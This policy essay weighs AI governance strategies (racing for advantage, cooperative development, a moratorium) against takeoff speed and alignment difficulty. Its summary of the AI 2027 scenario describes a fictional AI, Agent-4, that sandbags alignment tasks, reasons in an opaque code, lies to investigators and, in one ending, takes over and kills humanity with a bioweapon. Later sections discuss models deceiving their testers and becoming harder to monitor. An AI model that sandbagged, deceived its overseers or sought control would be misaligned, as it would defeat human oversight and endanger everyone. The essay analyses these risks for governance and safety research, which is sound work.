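One such body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed services, but it is a task force with 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the proper role of government.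 Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not operate as a research laboratory. Citing the Wall Street Journal's account of its charter, Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group will review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways for the government to respond better under its existing powers.

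This step comes closest so far to the beginnings of a chain of command, since an intelligence chief now coordinates federal AI policy and answers to the president. He does not command any AI company or data centre, however, and his stated priorities suggest that he would be slow to order a pause. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes him saying that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make it easier to deal with the other risks.

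Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed yet, because he gave the government until 2027 or 2028. He expected a frightening demonstration to change officials' minds, and the attack on Hugging Face was at least a mild version of one. Washington responded by asking the companies to supervise themselves. None of its measures pools their computing power, takes over their security or sets up an alliance to build superintelligence. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, four days after his administration announced a dialogue with China on the subject.

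## How the strategy fares when an assumption is wrong

The American government has not yet committed to a national project or a binding agreement with China. If it chose a project now, it would do so before anyone knew how fast takeoff would be or how hard alignment was. The race-to-lead strategy assumes a fast takeoff and tractable alignment, and the project would end differently if either assumption were wrong.

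| | What the project does | What it learns, and when | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, tractable alignment | Merges the laboratories, automates AI research and spends part of its lead on safety | Its methods work at each step, over a few months | The United States controls an aligned superintelligence, unless a rival attacks first |
| Fast takeoff, hard alignment | The same | Ambiguous warnings, a few months before superintelligence | Loss of control, unless its leaders stop on weak evidence and rivals stop too |
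| Slow takeoff, tractable alignment | Hurries and keeps its work secret for years | Its methods work, but rivals keep pace | Several countries have aligned superintelligence and distrust one another |
| Slow takeoff, hard alignment | The same | Repeated failures over several years, in systems still weak enough to shut down | Depends on whether its leaders can still stop |

When both assumptions hold, the plan can work much as Aschenbrenner describes. The main remaining dangers are an attack by a rival and a seizure of power at home. If either assumption is wrong, a lot depends on when the project's leaders find out.

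### Fast takeoff, hard alignment

The most detailed account of this case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario that follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it automates its own research. Its writers, who include a former OpenAI researcher, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later.

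By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Training mostly rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. OpenBrain's researchers cannot read what Agent-4 is thinking, because it reasons in an internal code that people don't understand, but they do have some indirect evidence. Agent-4 gets better at certain alignment tasks when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity repeatedly show signs that it is thinking about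 deception and AI takeover. In experiments with deliberately misaligned models, OpenBrain's methods do not reliably detect or remove the misalignment.

All of this could have an innocent explanation. Probes give false alarms, and AI systems often do better or worse for no obvious reason. The experiments show that OpenBrain could miss a misaligned system, but they don't show that it has one. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to an older model. Less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could give China the lead.

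There is very little time to settle the argument. If the company keeps racing, a vastly superhuman AI researcher follows in November and general superintelligence in December. Another year's worth of progress happens during each week of discussion, and the system under suspicion makes most of it.

The story then splits into two endings. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), the misaligned AI in the race ending rapidly expands robot manufacturing. Once there are enough robots, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

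In the slowdown ending, a committee of company leaders and officials votes six to four to reassess. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies about Agent-4's earlier research and catch them telling contradictory lies, which is enough evidence to shut it down. The company then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English so that people can follow it. Safer-1 makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead. In January 2028 the company has an aligned successor to Safer-1.

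One changed vote would have tied the committee. The slowdown ending also requires that Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity, fails to stop people from cutting off its copies. *AI 202X* quotes a passage from *AI 2027* saying that this ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". The writers think slowing down is the better choice, but they do not recommend the ending as a plan.

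This optimism about alignment matters for the strategy. If researchers can solve alignment about three months after slowing down, the problem was always tractable and OpenBrain had been using the wrong methods. If the problem were hard, OpenBrain would reach December with no lead and no aligned system. DeepCent would be just as advanced, with a model that its own developers also suspect is misaligned.

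OpenBrain recovers its lead because the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing American companies' AGI projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's. A national project that had merged the companies at the start would already have those chips, so it could not recover a lost lead this way. It might have a longer lead instead, and it would not have to worry about other American companies, which could be a large advantage. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, OpenBrain has two strong competitors only one month behind, because several companies were close to the front at the start of 2026.

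Even the slowdown ending leaves a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials in control of superintelligence. The president considers a deal with China but at first prefers a strategy called "We win, they lose". Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

### When takeoff is slow

If the five orders of magnitude (OOMs) of Aschenbrenner's takeoff took five years instead of one, a rival that started six months behind would finish half an OOM behind instead of two and a half. The American lead over China in 2026 is roughly half an OOM, and it has not let the United States dictate terms to anyone.

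A leader might still pull away gradually, as Anthropic hopes the United States will do with its advantage in chips. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, because the other states would see that they were going to lose and could steal or sabotage the work long before the lead became decisive.

If alignment is tractable but takeoff is slow, the project would leave the United States only slightly further ahead than it would have been anyway, and in a more dangerous world. Keeping the best models secret for five years, rather than for one as an emergency measure, would cost companies most of the revenue they need to buy more chips and prevent American factories and hospitals from using the models. If Jeffrey Ding is right that wide adoption matters more than being first, secrecy could even leave the country weaker. China, feeling threatened, would also have five years to build a project of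 its own. This need not end in catastrophe, since each country would have systems that did what it wanted.

Time is much more valuable if alignment is hard. AI systems could fail in alarming ways for years before any was capable of taking over, and researchers could study each failure. Suppose alignment needs 20 years of research at today's pace, and AI assistance doubles the pace. A five-year takeoff would then allow ten years' worth of research. A race that shortened takeoff to three years would allow only six, while a slowdown that stretched it to ten years would allow all 20.

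Racing could also waste this time in other ways. It pressures governments to move chips and people from alignment work to capability work. Secrecy would hide the failures from outsiders who might understand them. OpenAI gave outside investigators six days on its premises to study the attack on Hugging Face, but a military project would have much more reason to refuse such access. Secrecy would also make it harder to show China that the problem was real.

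Sharing the evidence might not be enough. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 but carries on because it cannot slow down without falling further behind. Extra time also does not guarantee clear evidence. *How difficult is AI alignment* describes how alignment becomes harder to verify as the problem gets more difficult, and in the worst cases, systems deceive the people testing them. Several years of good test results could therefore mean either that alignment was easy or that it was very hard.

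### Three strategies compared

In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) ask which circumstances suit each of three strategies. They call the race-to-lead strategy Strategic Advantage, and say Aschenbrenner and Hammond have set it out most clearly. Under this strategy, the United States or an alliance nationalises the AI laboratories, formally or in practice, and uses aligned AI to establish a dominant position.

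Under Cooperative Development, nobody tries to dominate, and governments use regulation and partnerships with companies to keep trustworthy developers ahead of reckless ones. The trustworthy developers use their lead to build defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases, and spread them widely. The strategy assumes that dangerous capabilities will eventually reach many people, and aims to have the defences ready first.

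A Global Moratorium stops AI development above a certain capability level until researchers and governments have made it safer to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one in detail. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used for training, track AI chips, and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI.

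Martin and colleagues compare these strategies on two scales. One is the time until AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task, a capability close to AGI. They call under five years short, five to 20 years medium, and over 20 years long.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which expanded on posts by Chris Olah of Anthropic, sets out a ten-level scale of how hard alignment could be. At levels 1 to 3, current techniques such as training on human ratings are enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers need methods that are still experimental, such as scalable oversight and probes of a model's internal workings. Levels 8 to 10 require fundamentally new approaches, and at the top of the scale alignment is impossible.

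Their preferences, which they show as a heat map, come to roughly this:

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years to AGI | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if AGI is extremely close | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Levels 4–7 | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium, depending on difficulty | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight, though Strategic Advantage keeps some appeal at levels 5–6 | Cooperative Development |
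| Levels 8–10 | Moratorium | Mostly a moratorium, especially if AGI is less than ten years away | Cooperative Development |

Martin and colleagues favour the most aggressive strategy when alignment is easy, mainly to prevent misuse. If AGI arrives soon and is easy to control, many people could quickly get powerful systems that do whatever they ask, including designing weapons. Defences take time because a whole society has to adopt them, and one person with the technology could attack before then. A single dominant project could keep the most dangerous systems out of circulation. Short timelines also leave less time to negotiate and give each country more reason to break an agreement.

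If alignment is moderately difficult, a central project has another advantage. Its leaders can put as much effort into alignment as they judge necessary, while a regulator has to get several competing companies to do so and may struggle to measure whether they have. Strategic Advantage therefore keeps some of its appeal on longer timelines at levels 5 and 6. At levels 8 and above, Martin and colleagues call the competition a "suicide race", because any country that wins builds a system it can't control.

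They also warn that adopting Strategic Advantage too early is counterproductive. If AGI is 15 years away, a crash programme starts an arms race at once but may not secure a decisive advantage any sooner. It would also bring AGI forward, leaving fewer years for alignment and diplomacy. If AGI is only two years away, there are fewer such years to lose.

The grid depends on the generous assumptions that a government starts out indifferent between the three strategies and that all three are feasible. Martin and colleagues themselves call the first unrealistic. They defend the second, but they think Cooperative Development would be the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium the hardest. They also consider Strategic Advantage the riskiest in itself, so a government that gave much weight to war or tyranny would choose it less often than the grid indicates.

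A more serious problem is that the grid is based on timelines, while much of the argument is about takeoff speed. Martin and colleagues expect long timelines to go with slow takeoff, but takeoff could also be slow if timelines are short. AGI could arrive in 2028 and take five years to become superintelligence, which would fit the evidence from 2026 fairly well. The grid would then favour Strategic Advantage if alignment was easy. Yet when discussing takeoff, they say that this strategy suits fast takeoffs and Cooperative Development works best in slow ones. A government relying on the grid could start a race because AGI was close, even though a slow takeoff would leave time for cooperation.

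### Acting without knowing the difficulty

One reader objected that the grid gives the best strategy for a known level of alignment difficulty, when no government will know that level. The reader argued that misalignment could be so much worse than a moratorium that even a modest chance of hard alignment should favour the moratorium. On this view, racing makes sense only for a government that is very confident that alignment is easy, that AGI is close, that it will win, and that its own victory is better than its rival's. The reader also doubted that people should take the benefits of an American victory for granted.

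A co-author of the analysis conceded much of this. He agreed that its preferences assume the circumstances are known, and that modelling the full probabilities would probably strengthen the case for a moratorium, especially if short timelines or hard alignment seemed likely. But he argued that a moratorium risks more than delay, because if a careful country stops and a careless one builds a misaligned system, the result is just as bad as if the careful country had built it. He also said that preferring American to Chinese control would not justify the strategy on its own, and that the stronger argument is that one accountable project is safer than letting dangerous capabilities spread to anyone who wants them.

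In Katzke and Futerman's example, building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and leaving it to China carries a 20 per cent risk. If nothing else changes, building remains the better choice until the risk of losing control passes 20 per cent.

| Change to the example | Risk of disaster if the US builds | Risk of disaster if it stops | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | Build |
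| Haste doubles the risk of losing control | 20% | 20% | Neither |
| Racing adds a 15% risk of an equally disastrous war | 23.5% | 20% | Stop |
| Verified restraint cuts the chance that China builds to 5% | 10% | 5% | Stop |
| Alignment is hard, with a 60% risk of losing control | 60% | 20% | Stop |
| Alignment is hard and China is 90% likely to build | 60% | 90% | Build |

The original example leaves out how racing itself could cause harm. If a war would be as bad as losing control, racing stops being the safer choice once it carries about an 11 per cent chance of war, or about 22 per cent if a war would be half as bad. A race also tends to move resources from control to capability, so the example's 10 per cent risk of losing control may be right for a careful project but too low for a hurried one.

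The result also depends on whether a Chinese victory would be as bad as human extinction. Katzke and Futerman assume that it would be for a government that puts national survival first, but they mention that the physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of the atomic bomb, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Suppose that China also has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that living under Chinese dominance would be a third as bad as a loss of control. Stopping then carries the equivalent of an 8 per cent risk of losing control, and the United States should stop.

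The last row is the racers' best case. If a rival will almost certainly build superintelligence anyway, a government can rationally gamble at very poor odds to get there first. The gamble is rational only while the government's chance of success is higher than the chance that its rival fails to build, and at the top of the difficulty scale nobody gains anything by winning.

These numbers can also be used to work out how much evidence would justify stopping a project. Suppose its leaders put the chance that their system is misaligned at 10 per cent and then see warning signs. If stopping carries a 20 per cent risk, they should stop once the signs are 2.25 times as likely from a misaligned system as from an aligned one. If stopping carries a 90 per cent risk, the signs must be 81 times as likely. OpenBrain's warnings could easily have been false alarms, and DeepCent was only two months behind,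 so by this reasoning the committee would probably have raced on. By making it less dangerous to stop, verified restraint by a rival would allow a government to act on weak evidence, which is likely to be all it has in a fast takeoff.

### Changing course

A government could start with one strategy and switch once it knew more. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that alignment is tractable, in which case building superintelligence carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster, and a 20 per cent chance that alignment is hard, in which case the risk is 60 per cent. Building in either case carries an average risk of 13.6 per cent, and stopping in either case carries 20 per cent, as before. If the government can find out which is true before the last stage, and stops only if alignment is hard, the average risk is 5.6 per cent.

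Now suppose that the race has frightened China into a crash programme of its own, making China 90 per cent likely to build superintelligence if the United States stops. Even excellent safety tests showing that alignment is hard would no longer help, because stopping would be more dangerous than taking the 60 per cent gamble. The risk goes back to 13.6 per cent.

Martin and colleagues consider Strategic Advantage very hard to leave because an arms race is difficult to calm down, and a country that has tried to dominate its rivals will struggle to persuade them that it now wants to cooperate. Cooperative Development is the easiest to leave. Governments could turn it into a moratorium by tightening the rules step by step, or into a national project by taking over the laboratories. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president does this in about a month, although he needs an existing law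 and companies willing to negotiate. But a country that had shared its technology in the meantime might have a smaller lead when it finally decided to race. Cooperation could also turn into a race without anyone choosing it, particularly if all the leading companies were in one country.

Governments could move from a moratorium to Cooperative Development, but chips might have improved and accumulated in the meantime. If available computing power kept growing by half an order of magnitude a year, it would be about 300 times greater after a five-year halt in training, and progress could then be very sudden. An agreement could reduce this danger by limiting chips as well as training, or by lifting the restrictions gradually. Martin and colleagues think moving from a moratorium to a race for advantage is infeasible.

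A government could also arrange in advance a moratorium that takes effect only when a particular event occurs. Martin and colleagues suggest waiting until AI can fully replace human scientists, or until an unaligned system deliberately causes someone's death. Development could then continue for now, and countries could agree on the terms before a crisis. In a fast takeoff, though, a system that could replace scientists might be only months from superintelligence, so the trigger would have to come earlier.

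The racers' strongest reply is that a failed moratorium could be worse than none. If careful developers obeyed and careless ones cheated, the careful ones would lose the lead that both Cooperative Development and Strategic Advantage need. How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose a moratorium carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster if it holds, and a 40 per cent risk if it collapses and a less careful country takes the lead. If racing carries a 10 per cent risk, the moratorium is safer only if it has at least a 79 per cent chance of holding. Now suppose alignment is hard, and the risk is 70 per cent from racing and 80 per cent from a collapsed moratorium. If the risk from a moratorium that holds is still 2 per cent, the moratorium is safer if it has at least a 13 per cent chance of holding.

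Better algorithms could also weaken a moratorium without anyone openly breaking it. One commenter on the analysis expected limits on large training runs to cause only a minor delay, because researchers would concentrate on getting more from small ones. Another replied that governments could control chips much as they control pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people use to make methamphetamine. Some pseudoephedrine always gets through. Similar leakage of chips would be tolerable as long as superintelligence required an enormous number of them, but much less so as algorithms improved.

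AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has since recommended a plan that combines cooperation with some features of a moratorium. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, on Scott Alexander's blog, says the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would scale up slowly under a "verified slowdown", so that development took perhaps a decade instead of a year. Rodriguez and Cox say that people would spend the decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, and would keep the process reversible.

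AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of winning under this agreement at less than 10 per cent, because it would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough. A reader objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, since the agreement would slow the United States even if the secret project failed. That gives China a real incentive to cheat if alignment is tractable and the United States would otherwise have won. If alignment is hard, China would gain much less, because a successful secret project would leave it with a superintelligence it couldn't control.

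## Whether fast takeoff and tractable alignment fit together

The comparison of four cases treated the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment as independent, but they may not be. If a fast takeoff makes alignment harder, the one case in which the race-to-lead strategy works as planned is less likely than it appears.

People who doubt that fast takeoff and tractable alignment fit together may have any of three objections. They may think the two assumptions contradict each other, or only that a fast takeoff makes tractable alignment less likely. Or they may accept that both could well be true, but object that a government that acts on one becomes less likely to benefit from the other. A good reply to one of these objections may not answer the others.

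### Solvable, and solvable in time

Hardly anyone claims that fast takeoff and tractable alignment contradict each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and perhaps the best-known pessimist about alignment, writes in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that he isn't calling the problem impossible. He thinks researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, half the length of Aschenbrenner's takeoff, if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turn out to work. His example of such an idea is ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It works much better in large neural networks than the more complicated functions that researchers used for decades before they discovered it.

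Yudkowsky denies that anyone will find the ideas needed for alignment soon enough. Developers can learn from weak systems, but the first system able to kill everyone has to be safe the first time somebody runs it. They also face a deadline, because he expects five other groups to be able to build such a system within two years of the leader. He writes that either limit alone would be a terrifying challenge by historical standards.

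In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but thinks people can learn a great deal beforehand from experiments and failures. In his view, the lack of a second chance makes the institutional problem vastly harder without making the scientific problem much harder. Companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late.

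When Aschenbrenner calls alignment solvable, he is mostly talking about the science, but his strategy also depends on the institution. A project has to find the methods within about a year, in secret and with a rival close behind, and then act on what it finds. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that people could align superintelligence given unlimited time and, if they could, a 60 per cent chance that a year of automated research would be enough. Suppose also that, if a year is enough, a hurried project with few outsiders to catch its mistakes has a 75 per cent chance of doing the work properly and heeding the results. The chance that all three conditions hold is about 40 per cent. Someone who accepts these figures could sincerely call alignment solvable and still expect the strategy to fail more often than not.

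The two assumptions are compatible, and both could come true in different ways. Alignment might be easy, with present methods needing only modest changes. Or it might take people a very long time but be solved quickly by millions of capable AI researchers, who would in effect write Yudkowsky's textbook during the year. How likely each of these is depends on how a fast takeoff affects the alignment problem.

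### What speed does to the problem

Writers define slow takeoff differently, so they can seem to disagree more than they do. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, and argued that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because people would have time to coordinate and solve alignment. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, suggests calling takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. AI that falls short of AGI could help the economy double in four years, growing about 19 per cent a year, and AGI could then lead to superintelligence in ten months. That takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, though Aschenbrenner would recognise it as his own forecast.

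Christiano is therefore more worried about speed than his label suggests. He thinks that once AI has a large impact, the world will probably become unrecognisable within years, with a real chance that it takes only months, and he says such speed makes alignment harder.

Katzke and Futerman try to show that the racers' own premises imply the danger. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, it must be able to defeat the world's armed forces, every other advanced AI system, and any plausible coalition of the two. Since rivals can keep up with gradual progress, such an advantage is much more likely if capabilities improve extremely quickly around the level of superintelligence. At that speed, control methods that worked on one system may fail on another that is orders of magnitude more capable, and nobody has time to invent new ones. The premise also makes a failure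 of control worse, because a system that could overwhelm any army would threaten the survival of the state that built it.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish everything Katzke and Futerman conclude from it. They say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and claim only that it is much more likely if superintelligence is decisive. Yet they end by saying that the probability is high. If the chance were 1 per cent in a gradual takeoff and 5 per cent in a rapid one, loss of control would still be unlikely, though 5 per cent is a dreadful risk to take with everyone's life. To show that the probability is high, they need a separate reason to think that alignment is at least moderately difficult.

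In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner himself gives much of the reason to think a fast takeoff would make alignment harder. He expects failures to become dangerous as quickly as human ratings become useless for training, so the first notable failure might already be a catastrophe. By the end of the takeoff, the equivalent of a decade or more of research would have produced totally different architectures and training methods, perhaps with riskier properties. He imagines a team that catches a system misbehaving and adjusts its procedure until the misbehaviour goes away. China has just stolen the model, and the team's automated researchers report that the measurements look good, but the team doesn't fully trust them.

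He is also cautious about his main reason for hope, that deep learning often generalises in benign ways. He warns in a footnote against extrapolating from current models to vastly superhuman ones. He says in another that many methods for reading a model's internals still rely on a supervisor smarter than the model, or on good generalisation. If so, those methods can't give independent evidence that the generalisation is good.

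Yudkowsky worries more about the gap between training conditions and dangerous ones than about the speed of takeoff. Developers can train a system only where its mistakes won't kill them, so its good behaviour has to carry over to conditions where its mistakes could. Some faults, including deceiving its trainers, also appear only once a system is capable enough. With no other information, he guesses that deception appears about halfway through the sequence of such faults, so about half of them would first appear in systems that may already be hiding things.

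Nate Soares, a colleague of his at MIRI, predicts something similar in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities start to work far beyond the situations it trained in but its alignment does not. Evolution is a common illustration, because it shaped people to have children and ended up with a species that could fly to the moon and use contraception. Soares says he is summarising his view rather than arguing for it. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than evolution, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He expects that people bred to be friendly and easy to correct would mostly be so across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones then carefully ran the breeding programme, he thinks it might break down only at a level very far beyond human ability.

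Yudkowsky's and Soares's worries don't require a fast takeoff. The distance from today's models to superintelligence is the same whether AI covers it in one year or ten. Speed matters most to people who think more time would help, and someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless in both cases has no reason to think speed matters much.

A fast takeoff also removes a fallback. If even automated researchers couldn't align superintelligence, Carlsmith suggests, people might try to enhance human researchers instead, for example by emulating human brains on computers. These researchers might have human values by default. But he worries that in a fast takeoff this approach would take more restraint than anyone could manage.

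### What automation gives back

A year is a short time for alignment research at its present pace, but that pace would increase during a takeoff. Christiano expects AI systems to generate ideas and recognise problems with those ideas well before they can double the speed of AI research. By the time they can double it, he thinks, they can also greatly accelerate alignment research. If both kinds of research went ten times faster, a one-year takeoff would contain as much alignment work as ten years do now. On this view, safety depends on how fast alignment research moves relative to AI research, and very little on how long the takeoff lasts.

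Carlsmith argues that any AI system capable of taking control from people could probably also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Somebody should therefore have AI systems that can do this research for at least a while before any system can take control. He is most frightened by scenarios in which AI labour massively speeds up capabilities work while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labour.

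Some alignment work will probably have to wait for people to weigh results or for slow experiments to finish. Suppose alignment needs ten years of work at today's pace, and a tenth of that can't be sped up. That tenth uses up the whole of a one-year takeoff, however fast the rest goes. A five-year takeoff leaves four years for the other nine years' worth of work, so the rest has to go only two and a quarter times faster than today. The argument from ratios therefore holds only if machines can do almost all of the work. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that AI can't fully substitute for the people making the hardest decisions.

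Human review may not need to slow the research, though. Carlsmith suggests that automated researchers could keep working while humans evaluate their work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. This would help a lot if mistakes were easy to undo. But if research ran ten times faster than today and the reviewers were a month behind, they would find a mistake after the machines had built the equivalent of ten months of today's work on top of it.

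Alignment research also starts at a disadvantage because it is a young field, with few good examples for an AI to learn from and few experts to give feedback. Carlsmith adds that AI tends to be much better at tasks that somebody has worked hard to automate, and companies have more reason to put that work into capabilities.

How much automation helps may depend on what drives the takeoff. Developers can often measure progress in capabilities with a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. If improving such numbers were enough to keep takeoff going, AI could improve very quickly while remaining poor at the vaguer judgements that alignment requires. But Carlsmith thinks capabilities research also takes creativity, taste and skill in interpreting results. If so, developers have to get trustworthy work of this kind from their AI systems before takeoff can go very fast, and alignment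 researchers could use the same methods. A fast takeoff that began this way would be modest evidence that alignment was tractable. But Carlsmith warns that the broader scientific abilities might arrive too late in the process to help.

The other hope is that the good behaviour of current models will persist. Christiano argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a leap from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. Even a one-year takeoff could in principle consist of many small steps.

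This hope is hard to reconcile with the rest of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expects only a handful of big training runs during the year, with better algorithms providing the jump. Some algorithmic improvements only make training more efficient, such as cleaner data or code that wastes less of a chip's capacity, and these shouldn't change a model's character much. But a decade's worth of improvements, found by machines in a year, would very probably include some that change how models think. Good behaviour is more likely to last if methods stay similar, but five orders of magnitude of progress would then be harder to achieve.

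A slower takeoff would give people more time during takeoff, which *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues is more valuable than time before it, presumably because researchers can then study the dangerous systems directly and use capable ones to help. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* makes a related case for letting AI spread through the economy before an intelligence explosion. Governments might use AI to make better decisions, although it would also spread misinformation and might help more people build biological weapons.

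But a slow takeoff is not safer in every respect. Companies would have years to train away the faults that customers notice, but no commercial reason to remove the rest. For instance, customers may complain about clumsy flattery but enjoy subtle flattery. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* also guesses, from very few examples, that people are more likely to halt a project when the danger is sudden and has a clear threshold, as with the fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without carefully evaluating it. However, a fast takeoff may not have a clear threshold, since Christiano expects AI systems to gradually get better at improving themselves.

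On balance, a fast takeoff probably makes tractable alignment less likely. The effect should be small for the first systems able to do AI research, which will look much like their predecessors however fast progress is afterwards. It should be much larger for the vastly superhuman systems at the end, which the race-to-lead strategy needs. Yudkowsky argues that no system weak enough to be safe regardless of its aims could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Disarming a nuclear power looks at least as hard as stopping everyone else from building such a system.

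### The chance that both assumptions hold

Suppose the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.5, which is generous given the evidence from 2026. Suppose the overall probability that alignment is tractable is also 0.5, where "tractable" means that the project could solve it in whatever time takeoff allows. The probability that both are true could still be any of these:

| Tractable alignment if takeoff is fast | Tractable alignment if takeoff is slow | Tractable alignment overall | Fast takeoff and tractable alignment |
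|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

The last column is the first multiplied by 0.5. Surveying people about the two assumptions separately would produce the same pair of answers in every row, but the strategy relies on fast takeoff and tractable alignment occurring together, which is more than twice as likely in the last row as in the one above it. If speed makes alignment harder, multiplying the two overall probabilities overstates the chance of getting both.

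Averaging different people's forecasts can cause a further error. Suppose one forecaster gives fast takeoff a probability of 0.9 and tractable alignment 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, and multiplying them gives a 0.25 chance that both assumptions hold. But if each forecaster treats the two questions as independent, each puts that chance at only 0.09. The figure from the averages is higher because it combines one forecaster's confidence in fast takeoff with the other's confidence in tractable alignment.

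Christiano is far more hopeful about alignment than Yudkowsky, partly because he thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong to expect sharp gains in capability. It is easy to combine Christiano's hope about alignment with someone else's forecast of a sudden explosion in capability, but anyone who does so has to explain why the hope is still justified.

It would be better to ask forecasters how likely alignment is to succeed if takeoff is fast. Much of the news about alignment barely affects that probability. A promising theory that needed 15 years of development would make alignment look more tractable in general, but it would do little for a project that had only one year. Evidence that takeoff will be slower than expected lowers the chance of a fast takeoff, but it doesn't show how alignment would go if one happened.

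More useful evidence would come from testing whether alignment methods keep working when models change rapidly. A developer could apply the safety training that worked for one model, unaltered, to a successor with a different architecture. If it worked equally well several times in a row, the figure should go up. OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Astra are mixed, because the model behaved better than its predecessor in situations it hadn't trained on, but its reasoning was harder to monitor.

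Developers could also test their foresight by writing down which faults they expect in the next model and then counting the serious ones they missed. The results would bear on a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could produce future problems early in the laboratory, but says this helps only to the extent that they foresee the dangerous ones and find solutions that still work later. Christiano replies that researchers can already study deception, and that if they solve it they can go on to study the others. A long run of correct predictions would favour Christiano over Yudkowsky.

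If AI assistance made a company's capabilities research three times faster and its alignment research only one and a half times faster, alignment would fall further behind as the company automated more. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI systems doing research beat people at reducing known faults, so the speed-up for alignment research should be somewhat higher for faults that have good tests. Nobody has measured a similar speed-up for faults that lack them.

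### Acting on the assumptions

A government that expects a fast takeoff and races to win it changes its own odds of success. A race draws resources away from alignment, and Katzke and Futerman warn that it might also lead states to choose quicker but more dangerous ways to build superintelligence. Pooling the country's chips could also make takeoff itself faster. Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, haste lowers the chance that a year is enough from 60 to 50 per cent, and the chance that the project does the work properly and acts on the results from 75 to 60 per cent. The overall chance of success falls from about 40 per cent to 27.

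Work on alignment can speed up takeoff too. Aschenbrenner finds it ironic that safety researchers invented training on human ratings, which he calls the biggest breakthrough in making AI a commercial success. Before that, models were capable, but nobody could steer them well enough to sell them. A method that made automated researchers trustworthy would similarly encourage companies to hand over more of their research. Success in alignment therefore won't necessarily leave more time for the next problem, though that is a poor reason not to look for such a method.

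Aschenbrenner could answer that the leader need not take the jump at full speed, since it would pause until it trusted its methods for the next step. This is the best way to reconcile his two assumptions. Takeoff could take only a year, and alignment is tractable because the leader chooses to take longer. But the plan then requires a long enough lead and the willingness to use it for safety. A project that must finish within the year to stay ahead has neither, so racing undermines alignment unless both conditions are met. Unlike the speed of takeoff, this conflict would result from the government's own choices.

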